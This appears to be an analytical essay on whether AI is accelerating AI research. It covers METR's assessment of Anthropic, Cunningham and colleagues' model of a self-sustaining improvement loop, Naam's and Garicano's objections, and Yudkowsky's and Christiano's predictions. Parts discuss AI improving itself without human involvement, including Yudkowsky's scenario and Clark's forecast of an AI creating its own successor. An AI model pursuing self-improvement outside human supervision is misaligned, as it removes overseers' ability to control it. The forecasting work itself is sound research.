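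The evidence about those models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on training, compute, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

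METR's estimate falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are added, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This helps reconcile METR's finding with the steady Epoch index, which follows the best model from any company. Anthropic could double its own pace while the overall frontier sped up much less. METR warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

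METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On these figures, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted researchers and seldom contributed fully autonomously.

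If compute growth did not speed up, software progress must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Suppose Anthropic's earlier progress followed the general rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a threefold annual gain from algorithms and a roughly 4.5-fold annual increase in training compute. Measured on a logarithmic scale, algorithms then supplied about 42% of the progress. For the total to double while compute kept growing as before, their contribution would have to rise 3.4-fold, which means a 40-fold gain in efficiency each year instead of a threefold one. Such a jump is possible, but its size is also a reason to suspect that the test scores exaggerate the change. METR cautioned that the index it used, which is Anthropic's own, covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement.

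Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information and took out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but said revealing what drove the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial interest in appearing to progress quickly.

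Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, describes sceptics as objecting that the report lacks rigour, largely because of the removed evidence, and that Anthropic's gains seem to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster than capability. METR's finding answers only part of the second objection. Steady growth in compute cannot explain why progress sped up, but it can explain much of the progress itself, and the new pace might not continue without it.

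Anthropic's estimates have risen quickly. In September 2026 it put the acceleration at 1.5-fold or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document published with the model, but did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7-fold. A few days before METR's report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

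### How strong the loop would have to be

Anthropic's staff and compute were still growing, so a doubled pace does not show that the loop sustains itself. In September 2026, Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether progress would keep accelerating without that growth. Cunningham works at METR, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

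return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the r of the earlier estimates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives

r = ln(3) / ln(3) = 1.

At this value, each doubling of efficiency makes further progress twice as hard, so research effort must double to keep up.

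The last quantity comes from the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch index. Across many models, the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so doubling algorithmic efficiency also adds 4.5 points. The research effort gained per point must then exceed

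1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15,

or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research as a whole 15% more productive.

The actual gain per point is much harder to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey reported with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

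4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point. With staff and chips fixed, doubling algorithmic efficiency would then raise research effort about 1.5-fold, when it needs to rise twofold. Progress would slow down.

The fourfold gain is the weakest input, and Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate. Staff may misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited previous research showing that accurate answers of this kind are hard to get. By October, staff answering informal polls at Anthropic put their speed-up as high as 12-fold. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In METR's own survey of technical workers, people reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold.

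A company's research also depends on experiments. If labour counts for a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, making researchers four times as productive multiplies total effort by only 1.6 (4^(1/3)).

Other inputs could make the loop stronger than the calibration suggests. The threefold annual gain in efficiency is one of the lower published estimates, and some estimates for the whole development process reach tenfold. The table shows how much a few such changes affect the result when all other inputs keep the values Cunningham and colleagues used.

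| Assumptions | Gain in research effort per point | Gain needed | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values used by Cunningham and colleagues | 9% | 15% | 1.8 times |
| Researchers twice as productive | 4% | 15% | 3.6 times |
| Researchers four times as productive, labour counts for a third | 3% | 15% | 5 times |
| Researchers twice as productive, labour counts for a third | 1.4% | 15% | 11 times |
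| Efficiency improves tenfold a year | 9% | 7% | Already strong enough |

An average over 16 points can also understate the recent gain. If AI made researchers only 1.3 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all 16, the later gain was about 14% per point, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has probably increased, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop was probably not self-sustaining over the period they studied, but do not rule out that it soon could be.

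### Why Naam's estimate is larger

In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, Naam put the loop's shortfall at five- to tenfold, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply less than twofold. The table shows that two disputed inputs can produce such a gap. Taking researchers' reported gains at face value and applying them to all research effort gives a shortfall like Cunningham and colleagues'. Discounting the gains and counting labour as only a third of research gives one closer to Naam's. The disagreement is mostly about how much present AI helps research, and much less about the mathematics of the loop.

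Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Naam expected each gain in capability to bring less of a speed-up than the last, and further progress to need exponentially more compute and money. There was also no sign yet of acceleration. METR's report has since weakened the last reason, though Naam could still point to the steady public index.

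The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion by comparing AI progress with spending. They found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. This comparison tests the loop better than the pace of progress alone, because it includes what companies spend. It cannot show what will happen once AI supplies most of the labour, since the cost of that labour may fall much faster than wages ever did.

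Both calibrations describe AI before the autumn of 2026. METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress from accelerating over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation. The loop was probably below the threshold in mid-2026 and growing stronger, but the size of the gap is uncertain by a factor of at least five.

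### The predictions of 2013

By 2020, human researchers at Google DeepMind had built AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicted most protein structures accurately but did not improve itself. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI could predict how proteins fold only after a long chain of self-improvements. No intelligence explosion preceded AlphaFold, and none had followed it by late 2026.

AlphaFold does little to refute the argument, because Yudkowsky never claimed that only a self-improving AI could predict protein structures. But it does show that a narrow tool can be enough for an ability that looks like a sign of vast general intelligence. It also shows how much of the scenario depended on later steps, since years of accurate predictions have not led to the molecular factories that the AI in the story built.

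Yudkowsky predicted "bottleneck or breakthrough" for minds that improve themselves without outside help, and expected the middle ground between the two to be narrow. AI's steady and growing contribution to its own improvement looks like that middle ground, but it does not count against his prediction, because humans supervise even the 26% of work that Claude leads at Anthropic.

The closest thing to a test so far is how AI agents perform when people stop helping them. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied carried out whole projects but produced nothing that the original authors would accept, and OpenAI's agents often needed people to step in within hours. On Yudkowsky's account, such systems are still at the stage where self-improvement stalls. Their failures fit his prediction but are weak evidence for it, because almost any theory would predict that unreliable agents fail when left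 alone. A real test would give an AI a fixed stock of chips and no human help, then measure whether its improvements shrank or grew over many rounds.

Christiano's prediction has done better so far than Yudkowsky's. Christiano expected AIs that were mediocre at improving AI to speed up research before any excellent one appeared, and the growing speed-up at Anthropic fits this prediction. Yudkowsky's theory allows for such a period but gives little reason to expect it to matter much. The evidence does not yet show which view is right about the later stages, because Christiano's also allows progress to become extremely fast.

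Yudkowsky also expected better algorithms to contribute more than hardware. At the rates Cunningham and colleagues cite, growth in training compute has supplied more than half of recent progress. But Yudkowsky was describing an AI improving itself, whereas well-funded companies run by people bought the chips behind this growth.

### What researchers and forecasters expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Interviewees mentioned limited compute in 11 interviews and limited data in five.

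Most participants expected AI to progress from assisting programmers to carrying out research by itself, but they disagreed about what would follow. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often thought AI would need conceptual breakthroughs. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already generate many ideas.

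One company researcher described a threshold much like Yudkowsky's, a "bootstrapping level" that depends on whether a model can evaluate and rank its own answers. Once models could do that, the researcher argued, human time would stop limiting progress. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is relevant here because it tests judgement as well as execution, but it tests the choice of a good next step, which is easier than choosing a good research programme.

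The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each view is. The interviewers found ten participants through their own contacts or other participants' recommendations. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort participants' positions into categories, and one author did the rest of the analysis. The interviews took place before most of the advances of 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

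Forecasts from the same period tended to be cautious. In a METR study published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting events) gave an 8% chance. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, his range was too low, at least for that company. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has been much less cautious, giving a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to create its own successor without human involvement.
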